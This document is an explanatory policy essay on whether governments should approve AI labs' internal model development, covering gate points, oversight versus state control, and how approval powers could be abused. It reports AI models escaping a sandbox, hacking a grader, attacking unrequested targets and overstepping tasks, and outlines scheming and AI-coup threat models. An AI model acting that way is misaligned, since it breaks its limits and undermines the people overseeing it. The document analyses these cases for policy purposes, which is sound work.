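# State control risks from government approval of internal AI development

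## What does it mean for a government to approve a lab's internal AI work?

Government approval of internal AI development is a proposed form of regulation that would require AI companies to get official consent for work they do in-house, before any customer sees the result. These companies, or labs, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers often identify such models by the amount of computing used to train them. One bill in the US Congress sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*.

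Most AI law so far takes effect when a company releases a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed the main American and European rules of 2025 and found that they deal mostly with systems that outside users can reach, although California and New York also ask labs to report on internal use. An approval gate would go further by requiring a lab to get a government body's consent before proceeding past a certain point. The worry is that a government that can withhold consent could use that power to decide what the lab builds and for whom, or could end up owning the lab.

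### One model's path through a lab

Claude Mythos Preview, which the lab Anthropic finished in early 2026, is a good example of the stages because Anthropic published dates for some of them in its *System Card* (2026). A system card describes a new model's abilities and test results.

In pretraining, the model learned from a large mix of web pages, other datasets and material generated by other models. Post-training then shaped it into an assistant. During training, engineers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. They also kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

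Anthropic's staff could previously use a snapshot of a model once it did well enough on the tests run during training. This time, early signs of the model's capability worried the company enough to add a 24-hour hold. Only a small group had access while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. These included replaying a week of real internal coding requests and having security staff try to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). Research leaders reviewed the results and lifted the hold, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February.

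The hold did not catch the most serious problems that appeared later. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. One version posted an employee's internal technical material on a public site, which the employee had not intended. Another was told to end a single test job and ended every similar job across the company. Anthropic changed the training at several points in response, and it also gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies. By 7 April it had decided against a general release and had offered access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model had by then been in internal use for six weeks. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).

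Those six weeks were a period of internal deployment, which means a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without any public release. Stix and colleagues use the term in much this way, for systems available only to the organization that develops them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider this too narrow, because labs also give sensitive internal work to models that the public can use. They instead include any model that does AI research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains core infrastructure. Under the narrower definition, any rules on internal use would stop covering a model on the day of its release, even if it was still writing the code for its successor.

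Writing that code is part of research automation, the use of AI models to do the research and engineering that produce later models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a lab may also use its models in its legal or personnel department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a spectrum of research automation in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). At the mundane end, labs have for years had models write code for filtering data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. Anthropic's threshold is research automation that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

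### Where a gate could stand

A gate could stand at four points on this path, and in 2026 Anthropic held itself back at every one of them.

Before training, officials would decide whether a lab may start building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). A government could impose a similar delay on a whole industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" in roughly this sense, to mean moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, produce AIs above a set level of capability.

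Before internal deployment, the government would decide whether staff may use a snapshot of the model, the question that the 24-hour hold settled for Mythos Preview. Before research automation, it would decide whether the model may help build better ones. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before this step after training each model that advances the frontier. Before release, the government would decide whether customers may have the model.

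Anthropic set all these limits for itself and can drop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would make some of them law, including speed limits on AI self-improvement. The version Häggström quotes is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may work on its successors, which a "qualified agency" could lengthen substantially. This is formally weaker than an approval gate, since the lab could go ahead once the time ran out, but an agency that can keep extending the wait would have much the same power in practice.

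### How internal gates differ from release gates

Unlike a release, internal use of a model often doesn't begin on a known day. Kwon and Casper point out that a lab can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. They imagine a system that a lab assesses in January and then retrains a little each day through February, while also adding tools and changing workflows. By March it may be a substantially different system, though no single change looked important, and it may have split into several variants. A single approval would soon be out of date. To keep up, approval would have to be repeated many times over a model's life, and someone would have to decide which changes are big enough to require it. California's law already has a similar problem. Labs are supposed to review their risk assessments before using a model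 "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. The lab would also need something from the government each time it had to get a new approval.

Approval requirements for internal AI work apply to unpublished research, where using a model is hard to distinguish from studying it. A model that runs experiments for a lab is doing operational work and helping develop the next model at the same time. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn rule could burden legitimate research. Pistillo finds it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, partly because the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development.

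Charnock and colleagues observe that figures on how a lab divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or let competitors learn of a new training run long before release. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This seems a sensible protection against rivals, but a government with the power to approve labs' internal work would then also hold every competing lab's trade secrets.

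The public sees almost nothing of how a lab uses AI internally, whereas users, researchers, journalists and competitors all notice what a released model does. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information to show that a system falls under their authority but cannot compel that information until they have shown that it does. Secrecy would also protect officials, because outsiders would not know if an agency held up a model for a bad reason or demanded a favour for approving it.

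### The ladder of government powers

Approval is one of several powers a government might have over a lab. They run roughly from the mildest to the strongest:

1. Reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large labs to send regulators confidential summaries, every quarter, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.
2. Inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data.
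3. Testing. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which the department formed out of the former AI Safety Institute, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced, and which now goes by CAISSI. It tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
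4. A temporary stop order. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
5. Prior approval. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.
6. Conditions attached to approval. An agency might, for example, let a lab's staff use a model only once the lab has secured the weights against theft.
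7. Direction. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, recounts the episode.
8. Ownership. The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and RUSI adds that President Trump and other officials have spoken favourably of stakes in AI companies.

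The US review of new models that began in 2026 is formally voluntary, which would make it testing rather than approval. However, the White House has not published the framework behind it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Oversight and state control

Oversight is government power to learn what a lab does and to stop defined dangers, while the lab makes its own decisions about everything else. Reporting, inspection, testing and temporary stop orders are all forms of oversight. Prior approval is too, provided that the agency may refuse only because of a danger that the law names. State control is government power to direct what a lab builds, for whom and on what terms, regardless of who owns the company.

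The two words therefore depend on who makes the lab's decisions, not on who owns it. A government that owns no shares might still run the company through its permits, while one that owns a tenth of them might leave the managers alone. Soft nationalization is state control that a government obtains through contracts, conditions, security rules or equity stakes, without a full takeover. Nationalization proper transfers the company or its key assets to government ownership. Neither would solve the original problem. Stix and colleagues mention in passing that labs may one day merge with government projects or undergo soft nationalization, and they note that many of the concerns about internal deployment would remain.

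Conditions attached to approval are a disputed middle ground because an agency can use them either to address dangers in the work under review or to direct the lab. For example, an agency might let a lab use a new model internally only if the lab logs everything the model does. That condition addresses a danger in the work itself. But the agency might instead require the lab to give the intelligence services early access, or to stop doing business with a foreign customer. Both are legally permits with conditions, but in the second case the agency has begun to choose whom the lab works for.

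One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the condition ends when the danger does. Stop orders under the FRONTIER Act would meet this test, because each order would have to state what the lab must do to get it lifted, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the lab had done so. A duty to supply the army has no such end point. The test won't settle every case, since a government can describe many demands as matters of security. The Commerce Department, for example, cited national security for the order of 12 June, which arose from a disagreement over a possible flaw in the models' safeguards. That sounds like stopping a defined danger, but the order also determined which of its own employees a lab could give access to its models, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers in order to comply. The order is listed above under direction because it reached into staffing, though someone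 who took the flaw more seriously could fairly call it a stop order.

### Capture, in three senses

Discussions of this subject use the word "capture" for different things. In regulatory capture, companies come to steer their regulator, which is the reverse of state control. "State capture" is broader and usually means private interests running a state, or large parts of it, for their own benefit, not a state capturing companies. RUSI, however, uses "capture" for a form of state control in which governments shape what labs may offer commercially while each lab has to bargain alone.

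The same institution can raise opposite fears. Two former government officials said in early November 2026 that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics worried that the executive branch would politicize the centre's decisions, and also that its findings would be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry.

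## Why give governments a say over models that have not been released?

A model can do harm before anyone outside the lab has used it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, warns of misuse and misaligned behaviour during internal work. It adds that even a stored model is dangerous if someone can steal its weights. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent these harms. The theft risk is plausible because Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter account of Amodei's second pacing essay.

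Rules that start at release might also never apply to the models that matter most. In a 2025 paper written mostly at the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues argue that labs have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job helps the leading lab pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues expect labs to use a growing number of models only in-house, possibly for as long as the models are in use. For models that a lab does plan to release, the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying the release unless development and internal use slow down too, because the lab would otherwise keep building on a model that the public can't examine.

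Stix and colleagues examine two dangers. People could lose control of a model inside the lab, or a few people at the lab could stay in control of it and use it to gain power over everyone else.

### Losing control inside the lab

The loss-of-control scenario requires a model that schemes, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper describes a model whose job is to improve AI research. It does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the lab gives it harder projects, more resources and more autonomy. It then runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its objective. Whenever it quietly gets around one of them and produces better results, that success reinforces the workaround. In time, evading oversight and gathering resources become stable habits. Such a model might hide copies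 of itself, weaken the monitoring software or sabotage safety research that could expose it. It would be well placed to do this because the lab would have it working on those systems and helping to train its successor.

Research automation would leave people less time to notice. The paper's calculation starts from an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so that a lab can reach the same performance with a third of the training computation. If a model raised that yearly factor from 3 to 9, the lab would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 3 is the square root of 9. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a yearly factor of 27 and a normal year's progress in four months. The lab would also want to put each better model to work at once, which cuts into the time for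 testing it. Outsiders might see no sign of the speed-up, because it could come from software alone, without new data centres.

This scenario depends on several assumptions, and the evidence for scheming was limited when the paper came out. Researchers had observed models scheming in controlled experiments, and the models had done it incompetently.

### What happened inside labs in 2026

The newer evidence comes from labs' own operations. OpenAI reported that one of its long-running models escaped its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability. Earlier models had failed to find one and given up on the upload.

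A more serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this case as one of two reasons for slowing down. Amodei admits that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers as a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company noticed only after the hack.

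These incidents are good evidence that labs miss important things in their own systems. They are weaker evidence of scheming, since a model can break rules to get a better score without having a hidden long-term plan. They also don't support approval gates well, because the Hugging Face attack took place during a cybersecurity test and the message board existed during training. A gate before internal deployment would have come after both, and would probably have required more tests of the kind that went wrong. Inspectors who watch training and testing as they happen would fit these cases better than a permit issued afterward.

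Amodei's other reason is research automation. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were producing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) the same month, and put the next breakthrough perhaps two years away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. By September, Amodei thought recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer.

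In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but they find its effect on the overall pace of research less clear. A lab whose models write nearly all its code may still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

### From company boards to legal limits

Stix and colleagues propose several overlapping measures, each intended to cover gaps in the others. Before using a model internally, a lab would test it for scheming and check that staff could control it. Written policies would determine who may use the model and for what. A dedicated board and a separate team would supervise internal deployment. The lab would describe the model's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies and plan for emergencies with them. The lab would still make every decision. Stix and colleagues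 address their recommendations to companies because the paper's scope is narrow, and they take no position on where governments should intervene. They suggest, however, that a government could offer energy supplies and better security in exchange for information about internal models.

Some of the pressure for stronger measures came from the labs' own staff. In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not yet call for a slowdown, only for the means to carry one out. A week later, the AI Futures Project responded with four options the United States could adopt domestically.

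The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could make labs use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers. The AI Futures Project considers this a stopgap that the government could impose with little setup.

Setting shares for how labs use their computing power would let some training resume. A lab might have to spend at least 70% on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including all training, experiments and AI researchers. Because the safety research is published, auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project is really about safety. A lab that used the safety share for capabilities research would fund the work and then give the results to its competitors. However, the more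 a lab has to publish, the less willing it will be to use its production code in safety experiments. The proposal therefore allows some redactions and starts the safety share at about 5%, to see what labs do with it. The government would meanwhile measure how capable models were becoming and adjust the shares.

Another option is an age limit that allows only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist with AI research. The public would then probably get each model before it could start work on its successors. Relying on older models would slow developers only a little when progress is slow but much more when it is fast, which is when the rule matters most. The AI Futures Project recommends adopting either this limit or the full set of compute shares.

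The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each lab's work over a coming period, and the lab would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below the limit. In the AI Futures Project's example, racing ahead at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the regime cuts this to about 40%. With three frontier labs, that would allow each lab roughly 1% a month, which would add up to a 40% risk after about 17 months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody knows how to measure takeover risk to anything like a percentage point, so the assessors' judgement would matter far more than it does in aviation.

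The AI Futures Project considers government approval of internal AI development the ideal regime if done well, but also the one most open to abuse. Approval would depend on an assessor's estimate, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. Rules on compute shares, by contrast, apply equally to every frontier lab, so officials can't use them to single out a company they dislike, and it's relatively easy to tell whether a lab has broken them.

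### Waiting periods

A waiting period involves much less judgement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed version. A lab would file a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the lab could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The hash ties the wait to one set of weights, so a lab couldn't file one model and deploy another.

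A legislature would set the length of the wait, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 because some problems, such as those of swarms or of models with long memories, take longer to surface. The rule would cover a model family once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give labs a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. A lab would need an official's approval only to go faster. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model already at large, and the legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke that decision.

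Ten days is short by current standards. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release.

Amodei's proposals became stronger during 2026. In June he asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter deployment only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. He modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration and intended it as a power over release. In his September essay, he asked labs to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company much as some bank supervisors do. He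 also called for companies and democratic governments to agree limits on the pace of AI, and for coordination with authoritarian states.

The plan Amodei published in November covers AI development inside the lab as well as releases. According to Parekh, it includes risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and mandatory testing by the government or licensed third parties, who could block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would stop a lab from training or deploying a model without matching gains in safety and security. The plan also includes the 60-to-90-day speed limit on self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, so more than one government might be able to block a lab's work.

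Most of these proposals don't require the government to consent to each model:

| Proposal | Who decides | Is government consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Layered company governance | The lab's own board and staff | No |
| Temporary pause | The government, for all frontier labs at once | No lab may resume until the government allows it |
| Compute shares | The government sets them; auditors check | No |
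| Nine-month age limit | The government sets it; auditors decide what counts as research | No |
| Maximum risk level | Assessors estimate; the government sets the limit | Not formally, but a bad estimate could stop work |
| Hash and wait | A legislature sets the days; an auditor keeps the record | Only to confirm early use in an emergency |
| Amodei, June | The government, using outside tests | It may block a release |
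| Amodei, November | The government or licensed testers | They may block training or release, and an agency may extend the wait |

It's therefore possible to accept the whole argument about internal danger and still reject an approval gate.

### Would the limits buy enough time?

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By itself, his speed limit would add much less time than that. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the limit in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures depend heavily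 on the forecasting model, but the reason for the small effect would hold in most others. A nine-month age limit addresses this better because the lab has to work with a much older model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, more than the United States can manage alone. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If they are right, a domestic approval requirement is at best a way to practise.

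### Objections to gating

Any rule about research automation has to define it, and the obvious definitions are too broad. Stix and colleagues' definition includes automated searches for better model designs that date from 2016, so a law with that wording would cover routine tools. Exempting safety research would help, but labs could then relabel other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if they proved too easy to game.

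The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would instead specify which automated activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources into new applications or safer automation. This is a much narrower target, but someone still has to decide which activities to include. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a discouraging precedent: four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

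Governments also lack people who can make these judgements. The same document examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. This requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Removing the deadline would give CAISI real power, but if it were understaffed, it could then halt a lab just by being slow. Requiring approval during internal development would make this worse because there are many more checkpoints than releases. Licensed private assessors might ease the shortage, but the AI Futures Project warns that labs would press them to find little risk, and that it's difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure.

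One objection is that Chinese labs would catch up while American ones waited for permission. In August the AI Futures Project put the US lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, so a four-month delay could use up much of it if China kept its pace. But much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms, so slowing American labs would slow China too. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It also argues that weak security makes racing less useful, because China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American lab built one. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claimed that the Chinese did not really believe in superintelligence and so weren't racing towards it, but that claim is now a year old and a poor basis for policy.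 On these estimates, foreign competition is a strong objection to a long unilateral pause but a much weaker one to a wait of a few weeks.

### Ungoverned labs concentrate power too

Despite these objections, the second scenario in the Apollo paper is a reason to hesitate before leaving labs alone. In it, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a model far better than anything outside the company. Schemes that once needed many helpers and left a paper trail might then need almost nobody. The group could use the model to write persuasive propaganda, exploit people's psychological weaknesses or carry out cyberattacks. It might begin with ordinary business aims and drift away from them. In the extreme case, Stix and colleagues foresee a coup against an elected government, which might not know that the model existed.

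A company normally depends on people who can object, resign or talk to the press, and research automation removes many of them. Labour movements would have little leverage over a company that barely needs workers, and a lab could train its AI systems not to strike. Amodei makes a similar point about governments in his June essay, where he argues that trained soldiers are more likely to refuse an unlawful order than a fully automated drone army. The danger in both cases is that whoever controls the models needs fewer people to cooperate.

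Nothing like a corporate coup has happened, and the paper's only real example is small. In 2025 someone at xAI, the lab led by Elon Musk, changed the standing instructions of its Grok 3 model so that it would ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok 3 was public, and a similar change to an internal model would be much harder for outsiders to discover.

When AI companies restrain themselves, they remain in charge of the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's pause in training could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the company to judge its own progress. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to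 delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He adds that bank supervisors, the model for Amodei's embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Without an approval gate, a few executives make decisions about unreleased models privately, under commercial pressure. Governments have a real advantage over them because elections and courts restrain governments. But governments already have armies, police and the power to tax, and a gate would add influence over the most capable models. If the work stayed secret, officials and a lab's leaders could also make a deal without voters or the lab's competitors finding out.

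## How could a power to approve become a power to direct?

A government that can stop a lab's work can also offer to let it continue in exchange for something. The law might not mention this exchange, and officials might never write it down. Officials could turn a power to approve into a power to direct in seven main ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### Delay as a threat

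Once a model is ready, the government's approval may be all the lab still needs to start earning revenue from it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that this would let an administration extract concessions. An official could do so without refusing approval, by telling the lab that the review needs more time, which might sometimes be true, and mentioning a favour at the same meeting.

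The threat of a hold could give an official strong leverage over a lab. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab loses $20 million for each day the government holds a model. An official asks the lab for something, and the lab believes that refusing carries a 50% chance of a 30-day hold. The hold would cost $600 million, so the expected loss from refusing is $300 million. Any demand that costs the lab less than that is cheaper to accept.

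In general, the threat is worth the probability of a hold times its length times the daily loss. A law that forced a decision within 10 days would cut the figure to $100 million. If the lab put the chance of a 30-day hold at one in ten, the figure would be $60 million.

This assumes that giving in removes the threat. If the lab still expects a 20% chance of a hold after accepting, then accepting lowers the risk by only 30 percentage points, which is worth $180 million. The official might also make more demands later. A lab that accepts a $100 million demand for each of its next four models pays $400 million, which is more than the expected cost of refusing once, if one refusal would end the demands. So a lab that releases models often has some reason to build a reputation for refusing.

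The threat fails completely if the agency can't hold the model, as in the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined.

### Holding a model inside the lab

Requiring approval for internal use can hurt a lab more than requiring it only for release, because a delay takes away research time as well as sales. Suppose a new model would double the speed of the lab's research. During a 90-day hold, the lab would do 90 days of work at its old pace instead of the equivalent of 180, losing 90 days of progress. If the model would triple the speed, the lab would lose 180 days. A competitor whose model was approved on time would have the faster research and could use it to build its next model sooner.

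The small delays in Gould and Bostock's forecasts suggest that doubling is a strong assumption for a single model. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a 90-day hold sets research back by only nine days. The government would have little leverage when reviewing routine upgrades and much more when reviewing a model that transforms research, which is also the kind it has the best reason to review.

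Even a review before public release can affect work inside a lab. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished US framework of August 2026 would limit employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review and require detailed logs of who used it. However, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. By then a lab may have used the model for months, so it would lose less than if it needed approval before internal deployment.

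### Conditions that have nothing to do with safety

The same bargaining works for demands unrelated to any danger. Loesel describes how an agency might first ask a lab to show that its model won't help users build a cyber weapon. Under a later administration, it might ask for proof that the model doesn't produce outputs the government considers harmful, or for an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy. Each request would seem like a small extension of the previous one, and the agency could describe all of them as safety requirements.

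People with quite different politics share this worry. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, the centre's director of innovation policy, generally approves of the June 2026 executive order that set up the voluntary review. But Stout warns that officials could later use such a process to pressure developers over lawful content, or to involve them in surveillance beyond what the law allows. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says it can easily imagine the administration secretly demanding unconstitutional control over content as a condition of release, and notes that the president has already issued an order against "woke AI". Neither organization gives an example of officials attaching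 such a demand to an approval.

If a lab needs government approval for internal AI development, officials could use that power to influence training. An official might ask for changes to the training data or to the instructions that shape a model's behaviour, and those changes might then affect every product the lab builds on that model. Users would see only the changed version and have no original to compare it with.

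A power to approve is much harder to turn into a power to direct if the law lists the dangers that can justify a condition and the agency has to publish its reasons. The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but it considers informal approval of AI models even worse. Under a statute, an agency has to decide on technical grounds, explain itself publicly and allow appeals. But somebody still has to challenge the agency. A US court might well strike down a demand about political content, but a lab has little reason to go to court if it would lose less by accepting the demand than by fighting it.

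### Early access for officials and their allies

Officials need access to a model to test it, and early access is valuable in itself. In the June order, the government asks labs to let it use a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", whom the labs and the government select together. RUSI calls this a "preview before the preview". According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners' privileged access may last. A lab and the government could agree never to release a model more widely.

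*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was choosing which companies got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

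The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Republicans could use the latest models before an election while Democrats had to use older ones, all in secret. How much this would help depends on the gap between the models. A month's access to a model that writes slightly better advertisements would hardly decide an election, but access to one that could plan a whole campaign or break into the other side's computers might.

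There's no evidence that either committee has received such access. A Democratic administration could do the same in reverse. The scheme would fail if the government had to publish its list of partners and the criteria for joining, or if opposing parties had to get any access on the same day. Government testers could also keep using a model for other purposes after the tests. Just Security notes that the order leaves unclear what happens to the government's access after 30 days.

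### Why unreleased models are a prize

Some people might want to escape elections altogether. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, examines this danger. It starts from a concern similar to Amodei's worry about drone armies, that AI could do the work of the soldiers and civil servants who can now defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate.

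The report identifies three dangers:

- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their models. A model might pass its security tests and act on its loyalty later, for example once the army depended on it.
- A few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. They could use it to gather power until they were able to stage a coup.

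Unreleased models are important to both secret loyalties and exclusive access. A secret loyalty has to be built into a model before it reaches its users, and exclusive access ends when others get a comparable model. If development required approval, officials would know that a new model exists and could get access to it before the public does. They could also trade their approval for a copy of the model or a change to its training.

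The argument has weak points. Replacing soldiers requires an army that runs on AI, and governments take years to buy and deploy military equipment, however good the models are. Exclusive access is worth less if several labs have similar models. An elected leader who already commands an army and the intelligence services might gain little from a testing agency. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control, concludes that coordination among AI systems could contribute to a coup but wouldn't amount to one. It draws on research into past coups, where armed units' obedience depended partly on visible signs of who was in control and whom others would support.

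The same paper presents a slower process as more plausible. Elected leaders who expand their own powers now erode democracies more often than classic coups do, and digital surveillance helps those leaders suppress opposition. An approval power fits this scenario better because the government would need only labs that were afraid to refuse it and models that made it cheaper to monitor its critics, not an army of loyal machines.

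Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend more government oversight of frontier projects, together with audits for secret loyalties and rules against misuse. They also want labs to share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They are as concerned about a lab's executives having exclusive access as about officials having it, a risk similar to the corporate coup that Stix and colleagues describe. Secret approval by a single office would make this problem worse, but having several independent bodies examine each model might reduce it.

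### Favouring one lab over another

A government can help one lab by delaying another. In the bargaining example, some of the $20 million that the delayed lab loses each day would go to its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who restricts one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. The Cato Institute expects an approval agency to punish companies that are out of political favour.

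Secret standards make favouritism hard to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting on the August framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. The public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered. Axios' sources said it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the framework was still unpublished in October.

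When models are internal, a lab might not learn that its competitor's model was approved in half the time. Favouritism is much harder if the same published timetable applies to every lab. An agency could also publish how long each review took, without describing the models. This wouldn't prove that a particular delay was unfair, but it would show whether one company repeatedly waited longer than the rest.

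### What inspectors learn

Inspectors would know a lab's trade secrets, which other parts of the government would find useful. A procurement office could use them to bargain over a contract, and a prosecutor could search them for evidence of unrelated offences. A corrupt official could pass them to a competitor or trade shares on them.

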